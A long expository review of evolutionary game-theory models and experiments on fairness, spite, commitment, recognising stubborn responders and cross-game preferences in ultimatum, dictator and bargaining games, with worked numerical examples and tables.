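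In populations with both groups and birth intervals, the simulations produced generous offers, a wide gap between offers and minimal acceptable offers, and distributions broadly similar to those in experiments. Birth intervals made little difference in large populations without groups. Schank and Miller conclude that combining groups with birth intervals changes how much individuals lose by making generous offers and by refusing them. They use simple genetic inheritance and leave social learning for later work, so it is unclear whether the result would hold if people acquired these dispositions mainly by copying others.

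Van Schoor examines a problem with the reputation explanation. Responders can become known for refusing low offers only if proposers make some, so once responders deter low offers, they have no chance to show that they would refuse them. Van Schoor handles this by calculating what proposers know from the offers and responses that actually occur in the population.

He distinguishes two kinds of reputation, and those in Nowak and colleagues' model are negative, because being seen to accept little leads to worse offers. If most proposers already make high offers, very little information is enough to keep offers high. But if everybody makes low offers, a responder gains nothing by avoiding a bad reputation, since people without one get low offers too. Fair offers can therefore survive in this model but cannot spread through a population that lacks them.

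A positive reputation arises when proposers raise their offers to somebody they have seen refuse. Suppose the usual offer is 1 out of 10, but proposers offer 5 to anyone they know has refused 1. If s is the probability that the proposer knows, a responder who always refuses 1 earns 5s on average, which is more than a responder who accepts 1 earns if s is above 20%. Refusing low offers can therefore spread even where everybody used to accept them. With positive reputations alone, however, the population may cycle, and responders keep refusing a substantial share of offers. In van Schoor's simulations, positive reputations move the population away from low offers, and negative reputations then keep offers high. This fills a gap in the commitment explanation, though it depends on proposers learning enough about a responder's past.

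### Fairness that comes from spite

According to the abstract of Forber and Smead (2014), which MindBlog (2014) reproduces, adding negative assortment to the ultimatum game made fairness more likely to evolve but also allowed spite to evolve. Negative assortment means that people disproportionately meet others who play differently from themselves.

Fixed strategies in Huck and Oechssler's game show how spite can make fair offers more profitable than unfair ones. Suppose everyone makes the unfair offer of 0.1, but half the population accept every offer and the other half, the spiteful type, refuse this one. Two people meet and play once in each role. If they meet at random, the accepting type averages 1.05 and the spiteful type 0.95. If each person always meets the other type, the accepting type gets 0.1 and the spiteful type gets 1.9. Spiteful people then spread, and their refusals make unfair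 offers unprofitable. Against a spiteful opponent, someone who makes the fair offer and refuses unfair ones gets 1, while the accepting type gets 0.1.

This explanation is related to Huck and Oechssler's, because small populations also have mild negative assortment. In UCLA's *Fairness 'can evolve through spite'*, Forber contrasts the result with the usual association of fairness with altruism and cooperation. The conclusion depends on whether people meet their own kind less often than chance would imply. Relatives and neighbours who share habits meet each other more often.

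Cross-cultural evidence also shows that people can be less generous without being less willing to refuse offers. *The 'spiteful' origins of human cooperation* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2010) compared behaviour in the ultimatum game and the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other cannot refuse. People in smaller societies gave less as dictators but were no less prone to punish unfair offers by refusing them in the ultimatum game. A general taste for equal shares would not easily explain this, since it should make people both give more and refuse more. Commitment and spite can both explain it, because neither requires a person who insists on a good share to offer one.

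Individuals within a society differ in the same way. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) used two large experiments to compare people's refusals with their choices in the dictator game. Those who refused unfair offers formed two distinct groups, one that also divided money fairly as dictators and one that was spiteful. In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) found that exceptionally altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than other people. The pooled distribution of minimal acceptable offers may therefore combine several dispositions, and selection need not have favoured all of them for the same reason.

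### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Experiments that vary who is responsible for an offer count against some simple explanations of why people reject it. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite Blount (1995), who found that rejection rates depend on whether the offer comes from the person who would share the money or from a computer, and Falk and colleagues (2003), who found that rejections depend on what other offers the proposer could have made. Refusing a given offer has the same monetary consequences in each case, so somebody who disliked unequal outcomes, or only wanted to end up ahead of the other person, would have no reason to respond differently. A disposition that deters low offers should depend on responsibility, because refusing cannot deter somebody who had no choice.

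Experiments on secrecy can show whether people refuse offers in order to influence others. Van Schoor cites experiments in which responders demanded more when they could acquire a reputation. Either commitment or deliberate calculation could explain this, so what people do in secret is more informative. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* describes an experiment in which participants could punish somebody for returning too little of the money entrusted to them. Participants punished unfair behaviour even when the punishment was hidden, but punished more when it was open. The hidden punishments suggest a desire for revenge that does not depend on deterring anybody, as Frank's theory of emotions requires, and the increase when punishment was open suggests that people also consider deterrence. Similar treatments in the ultimatum game would give more direct evidence about refusals.

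Population size could help to distinguish spite from commitment. The relative-payoff argument predicts that people will demand less as the number of rivals grows, so people in smaller societies should be more prone to punish. Marlowe and colleagues' finding that they were no less prone to do so provides only weak support. Akdeniz and van Veelen also report that in research by Henrich and colleagues (2006), the offer that would have earned proposers the most was relatively high among American students and residents of rural Missouri, compared with 13 other populations. People in large societies thus seem to be at least as demanding as people in small ones. Neither comparison is decisive, because the explanations depend on whom people were competing with when the disposition spread and how easily others could learn about their past refusals. Researchers would need to measure both factors, since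 small communities tend to have both few rivals and good information.

Long experiments in which people keep changing partners could test how much slow learning explains the rejection of unfair offers. Van Schoor cites several in which proposers learned much faster than responders, as Gale and colleagues' model predicts, but responders who simply dislike unfair offers would also change little. Using the strategy method throughout would show whether minimal acceptable offers gradually move towards 0 or still peak between a quarter and a half of the sum after many rounds. It would be difficult to explain a lasting peak by random mistakes, while a steady decline would suggest that people were slowly unlearning a habit from elsewhere.

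## Whether a stubborn preference can be recognised and whether it can be faked

Commitment explains why people refuse low offers only if proposers can tell beforehand who would refuse. But if proposers make better offers to people who look stubborn, everyone gains by looking stubborn, including people who would accept anything. Once everyone looks stubborn, proposers can no longer tell who would refuse. A stubborn preference can therefore keep its advantage only if people can detect fakes or if faking it has some disadvantage.

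### How much a bluff must cost

In the ultimatum game where the proposer offers either 5 or 1 out of 10, suppose that avengers look angry, and that some bluffers look just as angry but would accept 1. By the same calculation as for hidden avengers, offering 5 to an angry-looking responder is better if more than four ninths of the people who look angry are avengers. Offering 5 can therefore be the better choice even when more than half of them are bluffing.

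Bluffers and avengers receive the same offers, so their payoffs differ only when a proposer offers an angry-looking responder 1, by mistake or as a test. The bluffer then gets 1 and the avenger gets nothing. If this happens in a fraction m of meetings, avengers earn m less than bluffers on average. Suppose that keeping up an angry look reduces a bluffer's payoff by k per meeting but doesn't reduce an avenger's. Bluffers then displace avengers if k is below m and decline if k is above m. If angry-looking responders get low offers 10% of the time, a k just above 0.1 protects the avengers, even though a bluffer gains about 3.5 per meeting by looking angry.

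If bluffing does not reduce fitness, bluffers multiply until avengers make up less than four ninths of angry-looking responders. The avengers then die out, as they do when preferences are hidden.

A theorist cannot simply assume that k is large enough. In a passage quoted in *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Robson and Samuelson point out that evolution produced both the tightened lips and flashing eyes that reveal feelings and their connection to those feelings. They add that animals often mimic signals and that some people benefit from misleading others about their intentions.

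### Paying to find out whom to trust

Frank applied the idea of costly scrutiny to honesty. Suppose two cooperators who deal with each other earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector deals with a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. Defectors look like cooperators, but a cooperator who pays 1 can tell the two apart and deal only with other cooperators.

A cooperator who checks partners earns 4 − 1 = 3, because checking reduces the payoff by 1. One who trusts every partner earns 4h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if h is below 3/4.

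| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who checks | Cooperator who doesn't check | Defector if all cooperators check | Defector if none check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3 | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

When fewer than 75% of people cooperate, cooperators check their partners and earn 3, while defectors can deal only with each other and earn 2, so cooperators spread. When more than 75% cooperate, cooperators do better not to check. Defectors then earn 2 more than cooperators, so defectors spread. The population therefore stays at about 75% cooperators.

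If scrutiny costs s instead of 1, and s is below 2, the same calculation gives a share of cooperators of 1 − s/4. At a cost of 0.4, for example, 90% of people cooperate. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a short summary of Frank's argument, illustrates the limiting case with defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads, who could deal only with one another and would die out.

The result depends on what the payment buys. Suppose that each payment covers one candidate, so a cooperator has to keep paying until an honest partner turns up. This takes 1/h payments on average, and the cooperator earns 4 − 1/h. That never exceeds the 4h from trusting blindly, because

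4h − (4 − 1/h) = (2h − 1)²/h,

which is never negative. At a cost of 1 per candidate, cooperators have no reason to check, and defectors take over.

If inspecting a candidate lowers a cooperator's payoff by only 0.5, cooperators do better than defectors when they make up between about 25% and 85% of the population. Above 85%, cooperators stop checking. Below 25%, searching for one another reduces their payoff to less than the 2 that defectors get. Honesty can then persist only once it is common, because a few honest individuals are not enough to establish it.

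### Why toughness depends on the other side's curiosity

Frank's cooperators pay for their own scrutiny because they want to find one another. A tough responder, by contrast, depends on the proposer to look. In the ultimatum game with offers of 5 and 1, let v be the share of avengers and suppose that proposers can pay 0.5 to learn whether a responder is one. A proposer who pays offers 5 to avengers and 1 to everyone else, and so earns

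5v + 9(1 − v) − 0.5.

Without the information, the proposer gets 5 by offering 5, or 9(1 − v) on average by offering 1. Paying for the information is worthwhile only if v is between 10% and 87.5%.

If more than 87.5% of responders are avengers, proposers stop paying 0.5 to check a responder's type and offer everyone 5. Other responders then do at least as well as avengers. This matches Frank's result that defectors persist once cooperators stop checking.

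If fewer than 10% are avengers, proposers don't check and offer everyone 1. Avengers then earn nothing and die out, so a lone avenger can't benefit from being recognisable if proposers have to pay to recognise one. This fits Poulsen's finding that selection eliminates toughness in the ultimatum game unless proposers can directly observe it.

The 7–3 game has the same obstacle, but scrutiny has a worse effect once it begins. Suppose types are hidden and a share s of the population, below 40%, is obstinate. A player who always demands 7 averages 4.2, all of it from opponents who aren't obstinate. A payoff maximiser who can identify obstinate opponents can demand 3 from them and 7 from everyone else. This adds 3 for each obstinate opponent and raises the average to 4.2 + 3s. If the information costs 0.3, it is worth buying only when more than 10% of the population is obstinate.

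Suppose 20% of players are obstinate and another 10% have begun to check whether their opponents are. The checkers earn 4.5 after paying for this information, and the remaining 70% earn 4.2. Obstinate players earn 4.9, because the checkers always give way to them. Each checker benefits from knowing when to yield, but together the checkers make obstinacy more profitable. A high price for checking protects cheats in Frank's model, but in the 7–3 game it can stop obstinate players from gaining an advantage.

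When people can choose their partners, they seek out someone with a reputation for honesty but avoid someone known to insist on 7. Visible toughness is more valuable when the other side can't easily leave, as in a dispute between neighbours.

Honesty and an unforgiving disposition can still support each other. According to the summary of Frank's argument, cooperators gain from being known as both always honest and unforgiving when cheated, because a reputation for being unforgiving discourages defectors. Such a person refuses only when treated badly, so decent partners have little reason to stay away.

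### When the ability to deceive evolves too

In these calculations, the modeller still chooses the cost of information. *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, by Heller and Mohlin, lets selection act on people's ability to deceive. It also mentions a working paper by Gauer and Kuzmics (2016) in which each player decides how much cognitive effort to put into observing the other's preferences.

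In Heller and Mohlin's model, each individual has a utility function and a cognitive level. The lowest level doesn't reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more. When two people meet, the one with the higher level may deceive the other, but people of the same level never deceive each other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then makes the best choice given that false belief. Without deception, both players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

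Suppose that everyone in the 7–3 game is a guarded type with the lowest cognitive level, so everyone demands 3 and earns 5. A cleverer newcomer convinces a guarded type that the newcomer will demand 3, and then takes 7. When the deception fails, the newcomer demands 3 and gets 5. If the newcomer's level costs k and deception succeeds with probability q, the newcomer earns

5 + 2q − k,

which is more than 5 if k/q is below 2.

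Heller and Mohlin state this condition for games in general. The deviation gain, g, is the most that a player can gain by departing from the efficient action when everybody else takes it. In the 7–3 game, g is 7 − 5 = 2. The effective cost of deception, c, is the smallest value of k/q among the higher cognitive levels, where q is the probability of deceiving somebody at the lowest level. An efficient outcome in which everyone takes the same action is stable if and only if

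g ≤ c.

The proof requires an action that keeps the opponent below the efficient payoff whatever the opponent does. Demanding 7 does this, because it leaves the opponent with at most 3.

Suppose the second level costs 0.5 and allows deception in 20% of meetings, while the third costs 0.9 and allows it in 50%. The ratios of cost to deception rate are 2.5 and 1.8, so c is 1.8. This is less than 2, and a newcomer at the third level would earn 5.1. If the third level cost 1.1 instead, c would be 2.2, a newcomer at either level would earn 4.9, and the guarded types could persist.

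When players can demand any whole number, a population that insists on half is safer. In that case g is 0, because 5–5 is a Nash equilibrium, so the outcome is stable however easy deception is. A guarded type has to decide whether to believe the opponent, but a deceiver can't exploit someone who demands 5 regardless of what the opponent says.

Heller and Mohlin also find that in any stable population, people with the highest cognitive level must play efficiently with one another. Otherwise, newcomers of the same level could displace them by using the secret handshake, which nobody can fake because people of equal ability can't deceive each other. The population with 48% obstinate types is therefore unstable, no matter how much or how little the ability to deceive reduces fitness.

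Heller and Mohlin emphasise that much depends on the assumption that equals recognise one another. When they let recognition sometimes fail in meetings without deception, 3–3 is no longer stable, even if deception greatly reduces fitness, while 5–5 still is. DiGiovanni and colleagues also object that people who perform the handshake need a more complex strategy than people who always take the same action. If complexity reduces fitness enough, the newcomers can't displace an inefficient population.

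If the ability to deceive lowers fitness too little to satisfy the condition, there may be no stable population. Heller and Mohlin prove this for games in which any two different outcomes have different total payoffs. The 7–3 game isn't one of these, because 7 and 3 add up to the same total as 5 and 5. For games without a stable population, they conjecture an endless cycle in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperative for a while, then cleverer people exploit them, and eventually cooperation returns.

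Deception can persist indefinitely if the players have nothing to gain by agreeing. Suppose that the winner of a rock-paper-scissors game gets 1 and the loser gets −1, and that the ability to deceive lowers a player's payoff by 1 but always works on people who lack it. Heller and Mohlin show that a population in which 99% have the ability can be stable. Everyone gets −0.99 on average, because those with the ability give up 1 in every game but can deceive only 1% of their opponents, while those without it lose almost every game.

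The deceivers in Heller and Mohlin's model are unrealistically powerful, because they know whether the deception has worked before they act, and their victims never learn to distrust a convincing story. Heller and Mohlin chose this assumption to make deception as strong as possible, and they expect the efficient outcomes that survive it to survive weaker deception too. They suggest that a later model could let clever people imitate the signals of simpler types, while others judge how far to believe each signal. Such a model would be closer to the problem of the bluffer who looks angry.

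DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that people often have reasons to misrepresent their preferences, but still assume that preferences are visible. They rely on results by Jordan (1991) and by Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in which players who interact repeatedly and update their beliefs rationally can, under certain conditions, learn one another's utility functions. This defence applies better to colleagues or trading partners than to strangers who meet once.

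### Whether looking angry brings better offers

Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014), in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, showed proposers in an ultimatum game a film clip of a person who looked either angry or neutral. Each clip came with a written threat demanding either an equal split or 70% of the money. The angry expression raised offers when the demand was for 70%, but made no difference when the demand was for half. Presumably proposers needed no convincing that someone would refuse less than half, whereas a threat to refuse less than 70% is harder to believe.

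In the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, Reed explains the effect by saying that people find their faces harder to control than their words. However, van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that the people in the clips were actors who never had to accept or refuse an offer. The experiment therefore shows that a performance of anger can be enough to make proposers respond, but it can't show whether they would have treated real anger differently.

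An angry face may convey physical strength as well as a commitment to refuse. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) agree that the face is a signal, but argue that selection shaped its muscle movements to make a person look physically stronger, contrary to the common view that its shape is arbitrary. Someone who gives way to an angry face in everyday life may therefore be responding to the other person's apparent strength rather than their stubbornness. Strength doesn't affect the payoffs in a laboratory ultimatum game, but proposers may still yield to it out of habit. The two accounts are compatible, since a threat is more worrying when it comes from somebody both willing and able to carry it out.

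### Whether people can tell who will refuse

Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014), in *Predictably Angry*, tested recognition with people who made real decisions. They photographed and filmed 131 responders at Tilburg University before telling them what game they would play. Each proposer then offered the responder either €5 or €2 out of €9. All 62 responders offered €5 accepted, while 20 of the 69 offered €2 refused.

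In Amsterdam, the researchers then showed 304 observers pairs of responders who had been offered €2. One responder in each pair had refused and the other had accepted, and observers earned money for identifying the refuser. They were right 54.8% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the photographs for five seconds instead of one made no difference. With short silent videos, they were right only 51.7% of the time, which chance could explain. The published version of *Predictably Angry* (2018) describes the photograph result as 10% better than random guessing.

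Van Leeuwen and colleagues also wanted to know whether observers were detecting a tendency to get angry. Software that reads facial expressions measured the anger of 25 responders as they saw the low offer. Responders with more asymmetric faces became angrier, so the researchers used asymmetry to estimate the anger of the other 44. Seven of the 20 people who refused were in the top quarter for measured or estimated anger, and observers picked them out from photographs about 61% of the time. Observers did slightly worse than chance with the six who refused despite a low anger score.

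The software measured anger directly in 25 people, only six of whom had refused. The difference in anger between those six and the others was not statistically significant until the researchers added the estimates. These estimates are weaker evidence than direct measurements because they depend on asymmetry, which also predicted refusals.

An asymmetric face would be difficult to fake, unlike an angry expression. Before the game, the responders acted out several emotions for the camera. Those who later accepted the low offer looked just as angry as those who later refused it, so a display of anger did not help predict what they would do. An observer who always chose the more asymmetric face would have been right in 69% of pairs, which means the photographs contained information that the actual observers did not use.

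Van Leeuwen and colleagues also report that observers could distinguish two groups whom the researchers expected to become angry, those who refused the low offer and those who accepted it. Observers picked the refuser from photographs 58.5% of the time. The researchers describe those who accepted as having "fake angry buttons", but their photographs were taken with a neutral expression, before they had any reason to look tough. The result therefore doesn't show whether observers could detect a deliberate bluff.

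Other experiments have had mixed results. Van Leeuwen and colleagues list Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) among several studies in which people predicted others' cooperation better than chance, but note that accuracy in such studies is usually modest. They also caution that identifying cooperative people is probably a different task from identifying those who will get angry. In an ultimatum experiment by Jaschke and colleagues (2013), neither a trustworthy nor a dominant appearance worked as a commitment. Responders whose faces looked trustworthy received higher offers, although they didn't insist on more than others. Responders who looked dominant were willing to accept less, but proposers didn't take advantage of that.

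Binmore (2006) is weary of the claim that people can reliably reveal their strategic dispositions through involuntary facial expressions. He traces the wider debate to 1726, when Joseph Butler tried to rebut Hobbes's view that self-interest largely explains cooperation. In 1989, Joseph Harrington criticised Frank's model in a comment, and Frank replied. The experiments since then don't support the claim that faces reveal nothing, but recognition at 55% is far from the full observability many models assume.

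### Whether recognition is good enough to matter

The Tilburg figures let us estimate how accurate recognition would have to be to change an offer. A proposer who offers €2 keeps €7 if the responder accepts, while a proposer who offers €5 keeps €4 for certain. The low offer is therefore better for a proposer who cares only about money, unless the chance of refusal exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Overall, 29% of responders refused the €2 offer.

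Suppose a proposer judges from a responder's face whether the responder would refuse, and that this judgement is equally accurate for both kinds of people. If it is right 55% of the time, a responder who looks likely to refuse has only about a 33% chance of refusing, so the proposer should still offer €2.

| Accuracy of the impression | Chance that someone who looks likely to refuse will do so | Better offer for the proposer |
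|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 29% | €2 |
| 55% (observers with photographs) | 33% | €2 |
| 61% (observers, for the angriest responders) | 39% | €2 |
| 69% (always choosing the more asymmetric face) | 48% | €5 |

The impression has to be about 65% accurate before it changes the proposer's best choice. The table is a simplification, because a few faces may be much more revealing than others, and a proposer who can choose any amount might offer slightly more to someone who looks a little threatening. But it suggests that a photograph alone does little to protect stubborn people when refusals are this uncommon and proposers have only these two offers.

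Photographs of strangers may also understate what people can learn about each other in ordinary life. Acquaintances see how somebody reacts to small slights and hear about past quarrels, and a record of refused offers can support commitment without facial cues. On the other hand, the Tilburg responders had no chance to prepare a misleading impression, and people who know that others are judging them may be harder to read.

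### What would settle the matter

A more direct test would show proposers the faces of their actual responders before they made offers for real money. In the Tilburg experiment, where proposers saw no faces, 47% of them offered €5. At that rate, a responder who accepts everything would earn about €3.42 on average, while one who refuses €2 would earn only €2.37. To earn as much, the responder who refuses €2 would need to be offered €5 about 68% of the time while the other was still offered it 47% of the time. The test could measure whether seeing faces makes that much difference, which can't be inferred from a finding that observers do somewhat better than chance.

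Researchers would also have to give responders a reason to bluff. They could first record who refuses low offers, then let everyone prepare a facial expression or short message to show new proposers, and pay them according to the offers they receive. If people who accept low offers get offers as good as those made to people who refuse them, visible anger isn't a reliable sign of commitment in that setting. If proposers still favour those who would refuse, the researchers could vary the time and help available for preparing the bluff, to see how much preparation the others need to get equally good offers.

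Repeating the experiment with strangers, acquaintances and people who have watched one another bargain would show how recognition improves with contact. We could then compare the effort of bluffing with the money lost by refusing offers over many encounters. Outside the laboratory, a bluffer may also lose friends or get into fights, and these harms are harder to measure than a forgone €2. They matter because they make the disposition harder to imitate, and a disposition that others recognise only occasionally can survive if it is hard enough to imitate and seldom leads to a refusal.

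## Whether one disposition must serve in many games

Someone who hates unfair offers probably hates them in a shop, at work and at home, but most models of preference evolution deal with one game at a time. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, compare a disposition that succeeds in a single game to a virus that can take over a monoculture but would fail in a natural ecosystem. A disposition carried across games survives only if its gains in some outweigh its losses in others.

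### Aversion to inequality in two games

Güth and Napel's players meet at random in pairs, and chance decides which of them divides a sum. With probability λ they play the ultimatum game. Otherwise they play the dictator game, where the receiver cannot refuse. Players can see how strongly the other dislikes inequality, which the parameter i measures. If x is the receiver's share of the sum, the receiver's utility is

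x − i√(1 − 2x),

because the two shares differ by 1 − 2x. A responder accepts x only if this is at least 0. On a sum of 10, the minimal acceptable offer is 2.5 if i is 0.35, and 4.1 if i is 1.

A visible aversion to inequality therefore brings responders better offers in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, the receiver's feelings don't affect the outcome, and the dictator's aversion can only make him give money away. Selection in that game removes any aversion strong enough to make dictators give, but not weaker aversion, which doesn't change what they do.

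Aversion can also hurt proposers by leading them to offer more than the responder would require. How much this matters depends on how the divider's discomfort grows with inequality. If each further bit of inequality hurts less than the last, dividers give either as little as they can or half. In the ultimatum game, selection then stops at an i of about 0.35 and offers of 2.5, because somebody slightly more averse would get slightly more than 2.5 as a responder but would start offering 5 as a proposer. Dictators give nothing unless their i is above 0.5, so adding dictator games does not change where selection stops.

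Now suppose that each further bit of inequality hurts the divider more than the last. Proposers who meet someone about as averse as themselves then offer only what the responder requires, so their own aversion does not cost them anything. In the ultimatum game alone, aversion keeps growing and offers approach half. But dictators with an i above 1 start to give, and this limits how far aversion can grow if people play both games. Güth and Napel's formula gives the following results for a sum of 10:

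| Ultimatum games as a share of all meetings | Surviving i | Offer in the ultimatum game | Gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or less | 1 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 83% | 2 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 87% | 3 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 91% | 5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The change comes at λ of about 0.805. If i rises slightly above 1, the player's average payoff increases by about 0.6 per unit of i in the ultimatum game and falls by 2.5 per unit in the dictator game. Ultimatum games must therefore be about four times as common as dictator games before stronger aversion is worthwhile. Beyond that point, people become generous even to those who have no power over them.

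Everyone in this model knows which game they are playing, but they may be unable to feel differently about inequality in each one. If they can, a separate aversion to inequality evolves for each game. Dictators then give nothing, and proposers offer half, or 2.5 if each increase in inequality hurts less than the last. The ability to discriminate between games therefore changes behaviour only when each increase hurts more than the last.

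People could also dislike being behind without minding being ahead. If these two aversions evolve separately, the dislike of being behind grows, and the dislike of being ahead stays too weak to affect anybody's choices. Güth and Napel find a similar result when they add an ultimatum game with a third player who has no say. At first, some guilt about being better off than the third player can help a responder, because the proposer has to offer a larger share to make up for it. But in the long run, the proposer and the responder each take half and the third player gets nothing. Similarly, in an experiment by Güth and van Damme (1998), the proposer and the responder shared almost all the money.

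### Reciprocity without much concern for equality

Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007) use the same two games in *Reciprocity*, but their players also care about intentions. A person's ρ is the weight they put on returning kindness for kindness and harm for harm. Their ε, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much an unequal outcome matters to them when nobody intended it. Both parameters must stay the same whichever game the person is playing.

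In the ultimatum game, a responder accepts a share c below one half with probability

c / (ρ(1 − 2c)(1 − c)),

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. When ρ is 1, responders accept an offer of 2 out of 10 about 42% of the time, and a proposer has to offer 2.9 to be sure of a deal. When ρ is 4, they accept 2 only 10% of the time, and a safe offer is 4.1. A higher ρ therefore improves the offers a responder gets. It doesn't make the same person more generous as a proposer unless it far exceeds the other side's ρ. Selection pushes ρ up to the highest value the model allows, and offers approach half. The value of ε is irrelevant, because both players act by choice.

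A receiver in the dictator game has done nothing, kind or unkind, for the dictator to return. The dictator gives a share of

½(1 − 1/(ερ))

if ερ is above 1, and nothing otherwise. Selection therefore favours people whose ερ is at most 1.

The same pair of parameters can work in both games. If ρ is 20 and ε is at most 0.05, people offer 4.8 in the ultimatum game and give nothing as dictators. Strong reciprocity thus evolves with hardly any concern for equality itself. These people cannot have a separate preference for each game, but their concern with intentions has almost the same effect as if they did.

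Berninghaus, Korth and Napel doubt that human feelings are this flexible, so they also consider a lower limit on ε. If ε cannot fall below 0.25, ρ settles at 4 as long as dictator games are common enough. Proposers then offer 4.1 and dictators still give nothing. If ultimatum games exceed a critical share, ρ rises to its maximum and people divide almost equally in both games. The critical share is around 85% for a wide range of lower limits on ε, close to Güth and Napel's 80%.

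Both models assume that a few parameters govern behaviour in every game. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel point out that allowing every possible preference would let people develop a separate one for each game. The models therefore show which general disposition would survive, but not why selection would produce general dispositions.

### Players who ignore the other side's preferences

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a reason based on a penalty for complexity. They use the game in which a player who chooses a against b receives a(κb + m − a) and the stable weight on the other's payoff is κ/(2 − κ). They include both the usual players, who choose a best reply given their preferences, and players who commit to a fixed action whatever the opponent is like. Everyone knows the fixed action in advance.

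In the harmful version of the game, with κ at −1 and m at 1, payoff maximisers choose 0.333 and earn 0.111 from one another, but they choose less when they meet a visibly spiteful player. Players committed to 0.333 don't cut back, so a spiteful player with the stable weight of −1/3 earns only 0.108 against them. A population committed to 0.333 can therefore resist spiteful players, although payoff maximisers can drift in because they also choose 0.333 there.

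The spiteful population can also persist, but players committed to its usual action, 0.375, can accumulate in it by chance. If they reach about half the population, a payoff maximiser earns more than the spiteful players, because answering a fixed 0.375 with 0.313 earns more. Slightly less spiteful newcomers gain an advantage even sooner. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the spiteful population and the population committed to 0.333 are both neutrally stable, and that no strategy is evolutionarily stable. The same applies to altruism when κ is positive.

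Suppose that working out a best reply reduces fitness by a small amount, as in Abreu and Sethi's model. Players committed to 0.375 then do strictly better than spiteful players, because they get the same result without the effort. Players committed to a lower action can in turn displace the players at 0.375, because only 0.333 is a best reply to itself. In a population committed to 0.333, anybody who calculates gets at most 0.111 minus the fitness lost to calculating. However small that loss is, the fixed Nash action is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

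The proof requires a single equilibrium for every pair of preferences and a single best reply to every action. The 7–3 game meets neither condition, and Abreu and Sethi's bargainers can settle into many stable populations even though they face a similar cost. So although a tiny cost of rationality eliminates spite here, it does not eliminate obstinate demands in bargaining.

### One preference or many rules

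A player who uses fixed actions may need a different one for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues subtract ε_P from fitness for every distinct action such a player uses. A player who calculates its actions from a general preference loses ε_P once, for the weight it puts on the other player's payoff, plus ε_R for calculating. With two games, a player with a separate fixed action for each therefore loses ε_P − ε_R more fitness than a player who calculates.

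Suppose that people spend half their time in a game with κ at 0.5 and half in one with κ at −0.5, that m is 1, and that everyone maximises their own payoff. They earn 0.444 in the helpful game and 0.160 in the harmful one. Someone committed to 0.714 in the first and 0.429 in the second would earn 0.446 and 0.161, because the others adjust to these commitments. The average gain is about 0.00135, so separate commitments are not worth making if their extra cost, ε_P − ε_R, is larger than that. Calculating players then mostly meet one another, and a visible weight on the other player's payoff works as a commitment again.

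DiGiovanni and colleagues tested this idea with simulated populations of 10 players, who began with random strategies and revised them over 30 rounds. In each round, a player usually switched to the best response to one randomly chosen opponent, but occasionally picked a strategy at random. These random choices became rarer and stopped after round 21. The penalty for calculating, ε_R, was 0.00001.

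In one set of runs, players spent half their time in a game with almost no externality and half in a game with κ between −0.9 and 0.9. Players became spiteful when the second game was strongly harmful and altruistic when it was strongly helpful. When κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, they put almost no weight on the other's payoff. With κ at −0.01, the two games were so similar that everybody used one fixed action for both.

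Another set varied how often each game occurred. With κ at 0.5 and −0.5 in equal proportions, the population became mildly altruistic, which is plausible because the stable weights for the two games alone are 1/3 and −1/5. With κ at −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, spite evolved even when players spent only about a tenth of their time in the first game, and making that game more common hardly changed how strong the spite was. Spite does little damage in the second game because a player's weight on the other's payoff has little effect on anyone's choices when κ is 0.05. The games in which a disposition makes the most difference can therefore shape it more than the games people play most often.

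The last set varied ε_P, again with κ at 0.5 and −0.5. Without this cost, most populations ended up playing the ordinary Nash action in each game. At intermediate costs, they alternated between payoff maximisers and players with fixed commitments that exploited the maximisers. A cost of 0.0015 was enough for a general preference to take over in every mix tested. Total payoffs then peaked in most mixes, but were close to their lowest when 90% of games were harmful and the preference was spiteful.

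In the sets that varied κ or the mix of games, DiGiovanni and colleagues chose ε_P to be just large enough for a general preference to win almost every time. The results therefore show that such a cost can have this effect, not that real costs are high enough. A cost of 0.0015 is about 0.5% of the average payoff in the example, but it is 150 times the assumed cost of calculating. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio may look unrealistic, but they reply that people develop the ability to calculate once and must learn a separate rule for each situation and recognise when to use it.

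An environment with more games would make the assumption easier to accept. If 20 games each needed their own action and the average gain from tailoring them stayed at 0.00135, an ε_P of about 0.00007 would be enough. But a single preference might also suit 20 games less well than it suits two. *Smart Transformations* (2015) studies this wider question by comparing general ways of revaluing payoffs by their average success across a class of games.

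### Whether complexity defeats the secret handshake

In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, newcomers can use a secret handshake without penalty, which means they copy the incumbents but cooperate with one another. DiGiovanni and colleagues object that a strategy that treats opponents differently is more complex than a fixed action, and they assume it is also more complex than ordinary calculation.

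In the harmful game, suppose the handshake lowers fitness by 0.0001. Newcomers earn 0.111 minus this amount against players committed to 0.333, and can earn up to 0.125 against each other. They come out ahead only if they make up more than about 0.7% of the population. A few newcomers would die out, which is all evolutionary stability requires, but a slightly larger group would succeed. The committed players are therefore only weakly protected if the handshake lowers fitness very little or if newcomers tend to meet one another.

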